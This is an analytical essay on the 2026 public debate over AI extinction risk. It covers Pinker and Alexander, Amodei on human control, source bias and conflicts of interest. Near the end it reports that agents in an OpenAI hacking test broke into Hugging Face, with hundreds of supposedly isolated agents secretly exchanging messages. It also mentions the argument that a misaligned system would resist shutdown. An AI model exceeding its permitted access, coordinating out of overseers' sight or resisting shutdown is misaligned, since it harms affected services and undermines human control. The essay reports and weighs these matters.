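On 20 September Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate, saying that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". He accused Pinker of making or helping to spread claims that people fear AI only because they are men and that nobody can trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles".

Pinker declined the debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander's integrity, and said that he shared the commitment to rationality and effective altruism, "at least in their original, lower-case versions". So he endorses the ideals but distances himself from the movements named after them. He wrote that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person", and stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous.

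Pinker and Alexander were partly answering different charges. Pinker says he never criticised Alexander by name, which may well be true, but Alexander had complained about attacks on a group, some of which Pinker had only passed on. Calling a scenario preposterous is criticism of an idea, but passing on the suggestion that believers are unreliable because of how they live is an attack on people, even if somebody else wrote it.

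Alexander was not conciliatory either. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), published on 6 October, he told Pinker that "I think your public writing on this topic has been dishonorable", and promised to impugn Pinker's honour after dealing with the arguments. But he also produced a record of forecasts. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would still make mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. The next generation of models did this addition easily.

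Pinker also used a forecast. He opened his long reply of 23 November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker noted that *AI 2027* had named 2027, then six weeks away, as the single most likely year, though he acknowledged that the median estimates were somewhat later.

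Someone's forecasting record is personal, but it is fair to bring up when they make another forecast. That record would have been a better subject for the whole exchange than anybody's sex, lifestyle or honour.

### Amodei and the question of who decides

On 25 November, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

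Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, as Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished letting an AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

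The denial and the report can both be accurate, because Amodei was speaking for himself and Axios was also describing some of his staff. His distinction is sound for cars but less clear for an AI that runs a power grid or advises a cabinet, where thousands of delegated tasks might add up to something like government that nobody voted for. If employees do want a machine to take over decisions that now belong to elected bodies, that would be a form of technocracy in which the machine replaces the experts as well. But the views of some unnamed employees cannot establish what the company intends, let alone what people across the movement want.

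Amodei's own proposals would give government a larger role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asked for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. He also proposed that a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

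The December Axios article *AI leaders beg* reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can afford compliance staff that a new rival cannot. To support the charge, Sacks would have to identify provisions that burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. Some of the plan, such as the waiting period, seems to bind mainly the leading companies. Even a self-serving rule can reduce a real danger, so the accusation does not show that the warning is wrong.

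### When origins count

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a claim false merely because of where it came from. The mistake is easiest to see when anyone can check the argument. If a burglar tells a householder that her back door doesn't lock, she can try the door. But if he tells her that nobody else has a key, she has only his word for it, so it matters a great deal that he is a burglar.

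The public cannot check much of what it hears about AI, because it cannot examine an unreleased model or listen to executives talking in private. Axios urged readers to take Anthropic's warnings seriously but also called them "impossible to validate or appraise". It is therefore sensible to ask how the people making such claims came to believe them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the answer can matter. Suppose a listener thinks an unreleased model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and then an employee raises the alarm.

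| Kind of employee | Would warn if the model were dangerous | Would warn if it were safe | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had no fixed view beforehand | 80% | 20% | About 31% |
| Was convinced of the danger beforehand | 80% | 70% | About 11% |

The second warning is much weaker evidence than the first, but it still doesn't lower the listener's estimate below the initial 10 per cent. Discovering that a witness was biased removes a reason to believe him. It would be a reason to believe the opposite only if people like him were more likely to give a warning when nothing was wrong than when something was.

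Origins matter for judgements of probability too. Forecasters who give a 10 per cent chance of rain can compare thousands of past forecasts with the weather. Nobody can check Hubinger's figure this way, because humanity can go extinct only once. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a laboratory such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but a passenger who heard it from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane.

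When people have learned to think about a risk from the same teachers, their estimates are also less independent than they look. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked for the same company, so their three warnings are weaker evidence than three from people with no connection to one another. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent adds more, because he came to AI by another route. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI at 5 per cent. That is lower than Hubinger's estimate, but much too high for the concern to be dismissed as peculiar to rationalists.

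Financial and political interests are another legitimate reason for doubt, and nearly everybody in this dispute has one.

| Person or group | Interest | How it might affect what they say |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, but still holds OpenAI shares | Excitement about powerful AI could make him richer, and a ban could make him poorer |
| Anthropic's staff | Shares in a company preparing to sell stock to the public | The same, and rules might also keep out competitors |
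| Musk | Owns a competing AI company | He gains if rivals look dishonest |
| Goertzel | Has long worked to build general AI himself | He loses if governments stop such work |
| Sacks | Advises Trump and has close ties to venture investors | He has political and professional reasons to oppose strict rules |

The table doesn't help decide who is right. Musk has put the risk from AI as high as 20 per cent, so even his remark about a psy op was more a complaint about the publicity than a denial of the danger. What someone gives up can be more informative. Coxon gave up shares in a company that might soon be worth $2 trillion, which makes it harder to believe that he was advertising the company.

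### One of Coxon's claims, examined without trusting him

Coxon's most quoted claim is that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press and admit to more fear in private. Readers need to take his word for only some of these claims.

Hubinger and Marks, both prominent developers, have said under their own names that they hold the belief. Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan, though a person could sign it without expecting extinction.

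Coxon's date has weaker support. He wrote of the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. Marks did say it could happen within a few years. Nobody has shown how many people building AI agree with either of them. An anonymous survey of staff, run by someone outside the companies, would be a good way to find out.

The claim about private fear depends mostly on Coxon's word. Marks's remark about senior employees supports it, and so do reporters at Axios who talked to dozens of insiders over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". But Marks is an insider too, and the reporters did not name their sources. Coxon's background is relevant to this claim because a man from rationalist circles may have had most of his frank conversations with people who already agreed with him. The report about the public relations firm, if true, is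 also relevant.

A better check may come from the documents that companies must give investors before selling shares. Nolan points out that these must disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones. An executive can get into legal trouble for telling investors less than he believes, but usually not for doing the same in a post on X.

Whether AI could kill everyone doesn't depend on how many people sincerely believe it could. Some of the evidence is public. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluator METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the accounts Johnston studied attack METR too, but OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", even though it had reason to play it down.

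The break-in shows that a leading developer lost control of its systems during a test. That is far less serious than human extinction, and The Daily Wire fairly complains that Coxon never explained how AI would lead from one to the other. Others have tried to explain it by arguing that a much more capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Coxon's years in London have no bearing on whether any step of that argument is right.
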